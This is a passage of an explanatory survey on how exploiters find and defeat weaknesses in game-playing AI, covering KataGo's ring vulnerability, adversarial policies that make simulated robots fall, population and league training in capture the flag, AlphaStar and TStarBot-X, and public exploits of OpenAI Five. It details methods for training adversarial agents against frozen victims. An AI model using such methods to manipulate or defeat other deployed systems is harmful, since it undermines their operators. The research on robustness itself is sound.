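The atari exploiter won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter did against the undefended KataGo. Its progress then stalled, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But a stalled training run is weak evidence that a victim is safe when it searches deeply. The exploiter from the ninth round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits after training against no more than 512, and the original exploiter made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deeper search.

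The exploiter's 42% win rate against the final victim is below half, so it does not by itself prove that the victim is exploitable. At 4,096 visits, the highest win rate in the table is the original KataGo's 66%, which it achieved by playing better Go. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, that 66% puts the final victim's exploitability at this setting at 0.32 or more. The exploiter's 42% matters because the exploiter is otherwise a weak player, and the victim loses to it through mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

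### The cost of attack and defence

Training the nine victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took eight GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. Teaching a program to resist a known attack takes little compute compared with finding enough different attacks for it to learn from.

To save computation, the researchers gave some of the later exploiters less training. The exploiters from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly against their victims at 16 or more visits. Those victims were still exploitable, since the ninth exploiter beat all the earlier victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker exploiters had got stuck refining poor strategies. They also question how much the victims learned from training against such weak opponents.

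An attacker needs only one strategy that the defender hasn't prepared for, so the 18-to-1 ratio doesn't show that attacking is harder than defending. Attackers can also build on earlier exploiters, as the big exploiter did with 293 GPU-days of extra training. Including all the training behind it, the big exploiter took 9% as much compute to train as KataGo, similar to the 10% for the original exploiter.

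The defences helped when KataGo searched deeply. Before training on ring positions, KataGo lost 72% of its games at ten million visits. The May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits, about 150 times less search. At 4,096 visits, the best exploiter's win rate fell from 97% to 75%. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, this lowers the proven minimum exploitability from about 0.95 to 0.50. However, each network faced a different exploiter, and training the big exploiter for longer might have narrowed the gap.

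None of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness. An amateur taking over at the right moment could stop any of the cyclic attacks by capturing the inner group, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the stones. The results were mixed by the search standard. The gift, atari and stalling exploiters lost most of their strength when the victim searched more, but the victim needed more search to beat the strongest exploiters than to beat the copy of itself limited to 512 visits.

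Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient ways to find varied attacks, or training methods that learn a general defence from fewer examples. They also name PSRO and DeepNash, a regularised self-play program for Stratego, as promising approaches, but did not test either in Go. Another option is a program that keeps learning while an opponent tries to exploit it. These experiments do not show how well that would work, because all the exploiters trained against frozen victims.

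### Replacing the convolutional network

If convolution causes KataGo's mistake with rings, another type of network might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. At each layer, information can pass directly between any two patches. They trained the network by self-play from random weights, using the same general method as KataGo.

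The largest version had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. Its estimated rating at 65,536 visits was 3,974, slightly above the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. With faster but slightly weaker search settings, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, which early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. KataGo's developer had corrected that weakness by adding positions to its training, much as he later did for rings. This may have worked better for the Flying Dagger because it is a particular sequence in one corner, while rings can form in many shapes and places.

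The original exploiter won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the transformer's exploitability is at least 0.56 with payoffs of ±1. Training the exploiter from the start took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, but an attacker who already had the original exploiter would have needed less computation than the transformer's training took. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by trapping a ring, and found this the easiest of the attacks he copied.

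Both the transformer and a smaller convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original exploiter as they grew stronger during training. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower Elo rating, so transformers may have a slight advantage at equal strength.

The researchers also tested the 16-layer transformer on smaller boards, where it should do better if it was too shallow to analyse a full-size one. A retrained exploiter still beat it on 13×13. They then built an 11×11 position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer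 could solve it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent like itself may stop exploring unusual positions.

### ResTNet, a hybrid network

A network that combined convolution with transformer layers did better than a purely convolutional one when a ring was already on the board. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. Both were trained on a million games between strong amateurs instead of self-play. The convolutional blocks were meant to handle local fights, and the transformer blocks to connect distant parts of the board.

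The researchers took 24 positions containing rings from the original exploiter's games against KataGo. Each network played 30 games from each position against the same exploiter. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the hybrid lost 24%. The hybrid lost less often from every position, but its losses ranged from none of the games from one position to half of them from another.

The convolutional network had never trained by self-play, yet it still lost most of its games from these positions, so self-play may not be the cause of the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the mistake in both kinds of network. The comparison is only suggestive, because the convolutional network was much smaller than KataGo's and the games started after the exploiter had formed the ring.

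This improvement did not reduce the hybrid's playing strength. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a revised version of the same work, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that the hybrid won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Both networks had five seconds per move. The hybrid was also better at predicting ladders, long zigzag chases in which one player tries to capture a group. A separate output trained to predict whether the group would escape was right 80% of the time with the hybrid and 59% with the convolutional network.

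Neither paper reports training an exploiter against the hybrid. Wu and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the network could resist other kinds of attack, and they leave new attacks to future work. The exploiter they used had learned to beat KataGo, so its results give little evidence of how well it could do after further training. The pure transformer also seemed almost safe from that exploiter at first, but further training raised the exploiter's win rate from 2.5% at 512 visits to 78% at 65,536.

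## Simulated robots and capture the flag: population-based training

In Go, each repaired program could beat the exploiters it had trained against but still lost to new ones. A program that trains against many different opponents at once might do better, because a new exploiter would be more likely to resemble one it has already faced. Researchers often call this approach population-based training. The same name also refers to a way of tuning a network's settings that need not involve opponents.

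### Two meanings of population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the tuning method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It chooses hyperparameters, settings that researchers normally pick by hand, such as how far each update changes the network. The method trains several networks side by side with different settings and measures their performance at intervals. It replaces a weak network with a copy of a better one, changes the copied settings slightly at random, and continues training. The researchers call the copying step "exploit", but it is unrelated to exploiters. They also used the method for machine translation, where the networks never interact.

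In the other sense, the population is a set of opponents, and an agent trains against all of them. Every agent may use the same fixed settings. This version might reduce exploitability, whereas tuning settings only raises whatever score the researchers measure.

### Exploiting simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained exploiters against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The robots had practised against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps (single actions). Those old versions were a population of sorts, but they all came from the same line of training. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, without access to the victim's network. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

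The clearest result came from a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a human-shaped runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The exploiter played the blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The exploiter won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. In a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, the exploiters never stood up either.

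If the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. The exploiter won 39 percentage points more, so the pair's NashConv is at least 0.39, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The runner's own exploitability is less certain, because the two roles differ and nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would beat a perfect runner.

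A motionless blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior by the opponent was not enough to make the runner fall. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same exploiter, although it lost 78% against the normal blocker. The exploiter had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way.

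In a sumo contest between human-shaped robots, a robot that falls over loses, so an exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring rather than lie down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Exploiters did much worse in the same contest between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The opponent's joint positions made up 24 of the victim's inputs in sumo between human-shaped robots and 15 in the four-legged version. But four-legged robots may also be harder to topple. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports similar weaknesses in agents with few inputs and a full view of the game.

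### Retraining against one exploiter

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner by training it further against the exploiter. The exploiter's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training the runner against both blockers, with one chosen at random before each game, worked better. The exploiter again won only about 10% of games, although the normal blocker's win rate rose to 57%.

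Gleave and colleagues then trained a new exploiter against each retrained runner. These exploiters won at least as often as the first one and could also beat the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. The researchers saw some progress in this, since the new exploiters had to make physical contact instead of just confusing the runner. The researchers suggested continually adding new agents to the pool of training opponents.

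### Training against up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more opponents would make an agent less exploitable. They trained one agent against n opponents, alternately improving the agent and the opponents, and did not evolve any settings. The opponents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and differed only in their random initial weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so the total training was n + 1 times that of ordinary self-play. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main agent and trained new exploiters against it for up to twice as many steps as it had trained.

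They used two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by tagging each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, but the aggressor does not. The aggressor scores more the closer it gets to the target and the farther away the defender is.

Exploiters could not beat self-play agents in the original version of Simple Push. The researchers therefore added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 signals, which had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore the signals, but exploiters now succeeded when they played the defender.

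Both experiments measured how many training steps an exploiter needed to start outperforming its victim. In Laser Tag, exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat self-play agents that had trained for 25 million. Czempin and Gleave tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Exploiters generally needed more steps against agents trained with larger populations, although the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the populations grew. Training with 80 opponents almost doubled the number of steps the exploiter needed compared with self-play, but this defence took 81 times as much training.

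Exploiters that kept training still beat the population-trained agents on average. But their average score against self-play agents began to fall after about 20 million steps, so self-play looks safer in a comparison at 50 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think the exploiters' training was less stable against self-play agents. A real attacker could avoid this by using a version of the exploiter saved before its score fell.

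In Simple Push, populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 worked about equally well. Exploiters had to train for at least as many steps as their victim, and even after twice as many they had only a modest advantage. Two opponents may have been enough because the game has only a few broad strategies, or because a little variety teaches an agent to ignore the signals.

These results do not show that population training would protect an agent in a large game. Czempin and Gleave leave open whether the number of opponents needed grows with the size of a game or with the number of broad strategies it allows. Training KataGo with 80 opponents, each trained as much as KataGo itself, would have taken about 1.3 million GPU-days in total. A developer could train each opponent for less time, but *DiffFP* (2025) warns that cutting training short fills a population with weak players. A different method of attack might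 also succeed sooner.

### Capture the flag

DeepMind combined both kinds of population-based training in a much larger game, capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, a preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2019. In capture the flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and the map changed every game.

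Thirty agents trained together, each playing about 450,000 games in teams of two. For each game, the system chose one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with a similar Elo rating. An agent with an 83% chance of beating another was about one-seventh as likely to be matched with it as with one of equal rating.

The system also regularly compared pairs of agents. It used a threshold of 70% for the estimated chance of winning to decide when a weaker agent should copy a stronger one's network and settings. It then altered some of the settings by 20%, including how much reward the agent received for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged.

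The agents were rated just under 1,600, compared with just over 1,300 for strong human players and around 1,050 for average ones, according to PCGamesN. The researchers calculated a team's rating by adding its members' ratings. Two agents were therefore rated nearly 600 points above two strong humans, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 96%. The human ratings came from a tournament in which 40 experienced players played in randomly chosen teams and could not talk to each other.

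Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) show in *Capture the Flag* that an agent trained by self-play peaked below the level of strong humans. That agent also had a simpler network than the population-trained agents and used the game's standard points as rewards, so comparing them does not show how much the population contributed.

### Human testers as exploiters

To look for weaknesses, DeepMind asked two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, to play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. The testers first practised on a single complicated map that had not appeared in training. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and worked out how to capture the flag while avoiding them.

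The researchers then changed the map every game, as in training. Even after 12 hours of practice, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum noted that the fixed-map result appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself.

On the fixed map, the testers proved that the agents were exploitable, but the researchers do not give a win rate, so we cannot calculate by how much. On changing maps, the testers lost more games than they won, so they did not prove that the agents were exploitable there. But the agents may have had preferred routes on every map. The testers had only five minutes to find these routes, while a best response would exploit them from the start.

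Two people with 12 hours of practice can do only a small search for weaknesses. Human testers also have physical limits that an agent trained to exploit its opponents would not. The agents hit their target with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and attempted a tag within 258 milliseconds of an opponent appearing, compared with 559 milliseconds for humans. A human might find a good plan and still lose because of slower reactions.

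DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in 267-millisecond delay. The testers won 30% of games against these agents, strong players 21% and intermediate players 12%. Neither account reports an exploiter trained against the capture-the-flag agents, so the testers' results are the only direct evidence of how exploitable those agents were.

### Why a large population may lack variety

Adding opponents helps only if they play differently from the existing ones. In rock-paper-scissors, training against 80 players who always throw rock teaches an agent the same thing as training against one. Opponents with the same network design, goals and learning algorithm may well find the same strategies, even if they start from different random weights.

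*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperative games, gives a simple example in which two agents have to meet at any of four equally good landmarks. Four agents trained separately by self-play chose an average of 2.8 different landmarks between them, and in one run all four chose the same one. Four independent random choices would cover about 2.7 on average, so a small population can easily miss a strategy even without any shared preference.

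Because of this gap, an agent trained with such partners scored zero with the least compatible partner in a later test. An agent whose training partners had been chosen to cooperate badly with one another scored 1.40. These games are not zero-sum, but the result is relevant to exploitability because an exploiter looks for strategies that a population has missed.

Evolving a population can make it less varied. Each time a weak capture-the-flag agent copied a stronger one, two different players became nearly identical, and the weaker one lost any unusual strategy it had. The matchmaking also favoured opponents of similar strength, so a specialist that could beat the best agent but lost to most others would rarely have played that agent. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the population diverse was difficult.

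### Later tests with new exploiters

More recent studies have also found that training against several opponents leaves weaknesses. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared programs for competitive Pokémon, a two-player game in which both sides choose moves at the same time. Some had trained by self-play, some against a pool of their own past versions, and some by a method related to PSRO. The researchers trained new exploiters against the highest-rated program for each of four sets of teams. The exploiters had a head start from a network trained to imitate human players, and after three million steps each won nearly every game. Ding found that in Street Fighter II, new exploiters eventually beat the agents from every training method tested, including league training, which uses separate exploiters to look for weaknesses.

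*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a growing pool of trained exploiters. Its agents share a limited resource, and one selfish agent tries to take more than its share. On a scale where 1 is fair and 6 means no protection, the selfish agent scored 1.20 to 1.51 against agents trained with the pool, and 1.90 to 2.24 against agents trained only with an opponent that always claimed the resource. When competition for the resource was high, however, the opponent that always claimed it took more from the pool-trained agents than the trained exploiter did. The exploiter had learned to back down when the others resisted, so its score underestimated how much an opponent could take.

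## StarCraft II and Dota 2: league training and public play

Training partners that all play to win may settle on similar strategies and leave the same weaknesses untested. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, also trained against agents that were trained only to beat it, even if they lost to every other opponent. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call this method league training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019).

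StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and fight. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and AlphaStar chooses from around 10^26 possible actions at each step. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a game of this size, so the evidence comes from matches between agents and games against people.

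### Fictitious self-play

Self-play can cycle, because an agent that learns to beat its current self may forget how to beat an older one. Fictitious self-play, which builds on a method from 1951, trains each new agent as a best response to all the previous ones, drawn with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent throws rock, the second throws paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mix of rock and paper, so the third agent throws it too. Scissors and paper now do equally well against the mix, so suppose the fourth agent throws scissors. The fifth and sixth then do the same.

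After six agents, the mix contains one-sixth rock, one-third paper and one-half scissors. With payoffs of ±1, an opponent who always throws rock wins an average of 1/6 per round against it, so the mix's exploitability is about 0.17. As more agents join, the mix approaches a third of each shape, which is the equilibrium.

In any two-player zero-sum game, the mix converges to a Nash equilibrium if every best response is exact. But the newest agent alone may not improve at all. In this example it always throws a single shape, so it is as exploitable as the first agent. This result therefore guarantees nothing about the newest agent when a developer enters it alone in a match, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. In StarCraft the best responses are also only approximate, because each comes from a limited amount of reinforcement learning.

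### Choosing opponents by win rate

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post, fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents. One problem is that an agent spends many of its games against old opponents that it already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore developed prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the agent's results against them. If x is the agent's win rate against a stored opponent, then

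probability of playing that opponent = f(x) / (sum of f over all stored opponents)

The standard choice, f(x) = (1 − x)^m, favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger exponent m concentrates games on the hardest opponents. A second choice, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents. It is for agents that would otherwise lose nearly every game and learn little. The table shows how often an agent would play three opponents that it beats 90%, 60% and 20% of the time.

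| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Opponent beaten 60% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hardest first, m = 1 | 8% | 31% | 62% |
| Hardest first, m = 2 | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| Evenly matched first | 18% | 49% | 33% |

The weighting matters most when a single rare strategy beats the agent. Suppose the agent wins 95% of its games against 899 stored opponents but only 5% against one other. If all opponents are equally likely to be chosen, the agent meets that one in about 0.1% of its games, and raising its win rate there from 5% to 95% would add only 0.1 percentage points to its average. Under the hardest-first weighting, the agent meets the same opponent in 2% of its games when m is 1 and 29% when m is 2.

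### Main agents and exploiters

Weighting can only select among existing opponents. AlphaStar's league trains new ones, much as PSRO adds learned best responses to a population, but it gives its agents separate roles. Each of the three races has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so twelve agents learn at the same time.

All twelve start as copies of agents that learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. These imitation agents ranked above 84% of players. During later training, a penalty discourages every agent from moving far from human play, and the main agents sometimes earn extra reward for following a sequence of buildings and units from a human game. This helps keep a variety of strategies in use. In a simplified test, an agent trained without any human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used human data in all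 these ways.

The system regularly saves frozen copies of the learning agents and adds them to the pool of opponents. An agent's role determines whom it plays, when the system saves a copy of it, and whether the system then resets it to the imitation agent.

| Role | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved agents, hardest first; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
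| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against older ones if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All saved agents, hardest first | When it beats every saved agent in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

A main exploiter may lose almost every game at first, which gives it little to learn from. While its win rate is below 20%, it plays some games against older versions of the main agents, favouring those it is evenly matched with. Once it wins often enough or runs out of time, a frozen copy of it joins the pool, where the main agents must learn to beat it. The exploiter then restarts from the imitation agent, so it may find a different weakness. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated that main exploiters reset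 about once a day and league exploiters about every two days.

League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat. No exploiter trains specifically against them, so they can use risky strategies that would fail against a prepared opponent. Main agents reserve 15% of their games for old opponents they struggle against, and use those games for ordinary self-play if there are no such opponents.

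Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved agents. Each of the twelve learning agents had the same amount of hardware, so the nine exploiters used three-quarters of the computation, although DeepMind never intended to enter them in matches.

### Testing the parts of the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this method in shorter runs on one map, with both players using Protoss. They first compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters. They calculated Elo ratings from games against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

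| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, which would therefore be expected to win at most about 53% of games against it. But on average, the self-play agent lost slightly more than half its games against the past version that beat it most often. The two methods that trained only against past opponents forgot less but were much weaker after the same amount of training. Adding self-play to training against past opponents gave the agent the faster progress of self-play without the forgetting.

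The next comparison added exploiters to the mixed method. It also used relative population performance, which measures how well one league does against another when each chooses the best mix of its own agents. The researchers play every agent in league A against every agent in league B and treat the table of results as a game, as in Nash averaging. The score is A's expected win rate at equilibrium.

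| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo figures suggest that exploiters helped the main agents become stronger, although 40 of the 57 test agents came from an early stage of a full league. The population scores are harder to interpret because they cover the whole league. Some of the improvement may come from the exploiters' own wins rather than from better main agents.

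Vinyals and colleagues describe relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it is calculated using only opponents that already exist. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors league contains a rock player and a paper player, and another contains only a rock player. The first league scores 100% by always using its paper player. Always throwing paper still has the maximum exploitability of 1, because any scissors player would beat it.

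Within the full league, the main agents resisted most of the strategies the exploiters found. Counting only cycles in which each agent won at least 70% of its games against the next, about three million included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. In matches between Protoss agents, newer main agents consistently beat both older main agents and exploiters.

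Main exploiters also became less successful as training continued, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw a similar decline when they trained their own version of AlphaStar, but they suspected the exploiters were the problem. An exploiter that starts again from the imitation agent has to find a winning strategy against an opponent that has kept improving, within the same time limit. Both explanations could be true, and giving a new exploiter far more time against a frozen main agent would help to tell them apart.

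### Blind matches on Battle.net

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, against human players who had agreed to take part. The final agents for the three races played 30 games each. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. AlphaStar saw the game through a movable camera, like a human player, and had a limit on how quickly it could act.

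The matches were anonymous on both sides. DeepMind used several accounts for the final test to make AlphaStar harder to recognise. The accounts in an earlier test had lost their anonymity after 50 games. Anonymity made the rating a fairer estimate of strength because opponents could not prepare for a known program. Vinyals and colleagues state that it also meant the matches did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

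Some players beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies even without that preparation. Huang and colleagues found in the published recordings that Grandmaster players had easily defeated it with the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about its opponent's plans. DeepMind quotes professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz as saying he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

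DeepMind's researchers tested the main agents against 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, including the cannon rush, and the main agents improved against the set as a whole. But those opponents had not trained to beat the final AlphaStar. On Battle.net, a player who found a winning strategy could use it in one game without knowing who the opponent was, so a weakness might lower AlphaStar's rating by only a few points. Someone who knew they were playing the same frozen agent could use the strategy repeatedly.

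Han and colleagues also noticed in the recordings that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built armies from the same four types of unit in all its games against other Zerg players. This is another possible weakness because an opponent could prepare for those units, although the recordings do not show how much that would help.

### OpenAI Five's public games

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play repeatedly against OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a restricted version of the game. It could play only 18 of the 115 heroes. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it trained against its current self in 80% of games and against past versions in the other 20%.

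OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-against-one bot, but said it did not know how far this was true of OpenAI Five. The public event, Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had turned off the program's learning, so every team faced the same agent. Teams could return as often as they liked, and players discussed possible weaknesses on Reddit and Discord.

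*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. According to Packt Hub, 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned. Without these, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

The losses were not spread evenly. One team accounted for ten of them, and three others won three games in a row, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the first team won its ten games in a row:

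1. The players spread out along the map's three lanes, attacked buildings and avoided fighting the bots as a group.
2. They killed the computer-controlled soldiers heading for their base. Buildings are much harder to damage without these soldiers nearby, so the bots struggled to break through.
3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, because OpenAI Five had not learned to deal with it properly.
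4. They bought items that increased their damage to buildings and destroyed the main building before the bots returned to defend it.

Ten straight wins are unlikely to be luck. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and 99% of the teams never won a game. The team had probably found a strategy that won more than half the time, which would make OpenAI Five exploitable. But the win rate can't be estimated reliably from a streak, so the size of the weakness is unknown.

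OpenAI's researchers found a similar weakness early in training, when the program favoured large group fights over gathering resources and fell far behind if the other team refused to fight. It later became much better at the game, but the successful team in Arena still gained by avoiding its heroes.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that affect hand-programmed bots. The results are consistent with this, since most teams could not copy the winning strategy in three days. But having no easy exploits is a lower standard than resisting exploiters. Brockman also said, in comments quoted by ONE Esports, that some parts of the program were scripted and that more training would not remove this weakness, though the program could still learn about invisibility.

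Comparing Arena's results directly with AlphaStar's would be misleading because the games, opponents and rules were so different. OpenAI Five was far ahead of most of its opponents, while Battle.net matched AlphaStar with players close to its level. Arena gave people a better chance to find and reuse a weakness, but three days of human play is still a small search compared with training an exploiter.

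### TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computation. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and processed training data at about 1/30 of its speed. They trained only Zerg agents on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

The smaller league lost much of its variety. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack with either zerglings or roaches, and the exploiters also built few unit types. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent and so could not expose new weaknesses in it.

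Han and colleagues trained six versions of the imitation agent, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, to keep more strategies in the league. Some exploiters started from these versions, while others continued from an earlier exploiter that beat the main agent between 20% and 50% of the time, so that they did not have to start over with little chance of winning. The researchers also gave the main agent some handwritten rules, such as how to prepare for flying units, and later penalized it for moving too far from its previous version.

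In seven-day tests, the more varied exploiters clearly raised the main agents' population score but only slightly raised the whole league's score. The two scores therefore need separate attention, especially when only the main agent will play against people.

After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. It beat two players at Master level 11–0 and 13–0, and two at Grandmaster level 7–0 and 4–1. One of the Grandmasters said it was poor at multitasking, but no player had more than 13 games to test such weaknesses. The main agent still lost more than half its games against a few of the newest exploiters in its own league. Han and colleagues do not report training a new exploiter against the finished agent.

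### ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues gave exploiters specific strategies to try. Their method, ROA-Star, uses 193 strategies from human games, each described by its first 20 buildings and units and by other choices made during the game. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

- Half the time, it starts from the imitation agent and tries a strategy that the main agent has struggled to carry out. It earns reward for each correct step until its first mistake, which helps it to learn unfamiliar sequences.
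- In 30% of resets, it starts from the current main agent and refines one of the strategies with which that agent wins most often.
- In the remaining 20%, it starts from the imitation agent and has no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar.

The researchers also trained a network to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what the agent had seen. Agents earned extra reward when scouting made these predictions more accurate, which encouraged them to watch for attacks such as the cannon rush.

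ROA-Star trained for 50 days, with both players using Protoss on one map. Its main agent used 44 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for AlphaStar's. Huang and colleagues also trained their own version of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware and tested it against ROA-Star's agent from the same point in training. Each agent played every saved agent from both leagues.

| Measure after ten days | AlphaStar replica | ROA-Star |
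|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any saved agent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

With payoffs of ±1 and no draws, the lowest win rates imply an exploitability of at least 0.98 for the replica and at least 0.12 for ROA-Star. The replica may have lost to a generally stronger agent rather than to a specialist, so the gap between these bounds does not reflect robustness alone. The bounds also use only opponents saved during training, none of which had trained against the final 50-day agent.

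Huang and colleagues let three top professionals adapt to the final agent over repeated games. Each played it 20 times, in two ten-game sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss, and the third took a fixed fee.

ROA-Star won 12 games against one professional and 10 against each of the other two. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they tried more strategies, and it must have lost more than half of its remaining games against the two who finished level with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could beat it continually. That is reasonable for these 60 games, but the falling win rates suggest that the players were still learning useful strategies when the test ended. The researchers do not report training an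 exploiter against the frozen final agent.

### Minimax Exploiter

Exploiters need less training if they can learn during a game instead of waiting to see who wins. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used the main agent's own estimates to provide this information. After each action, the exploiter receives

exploiter's reward = game reward − α × γ × main agent's value for the next position

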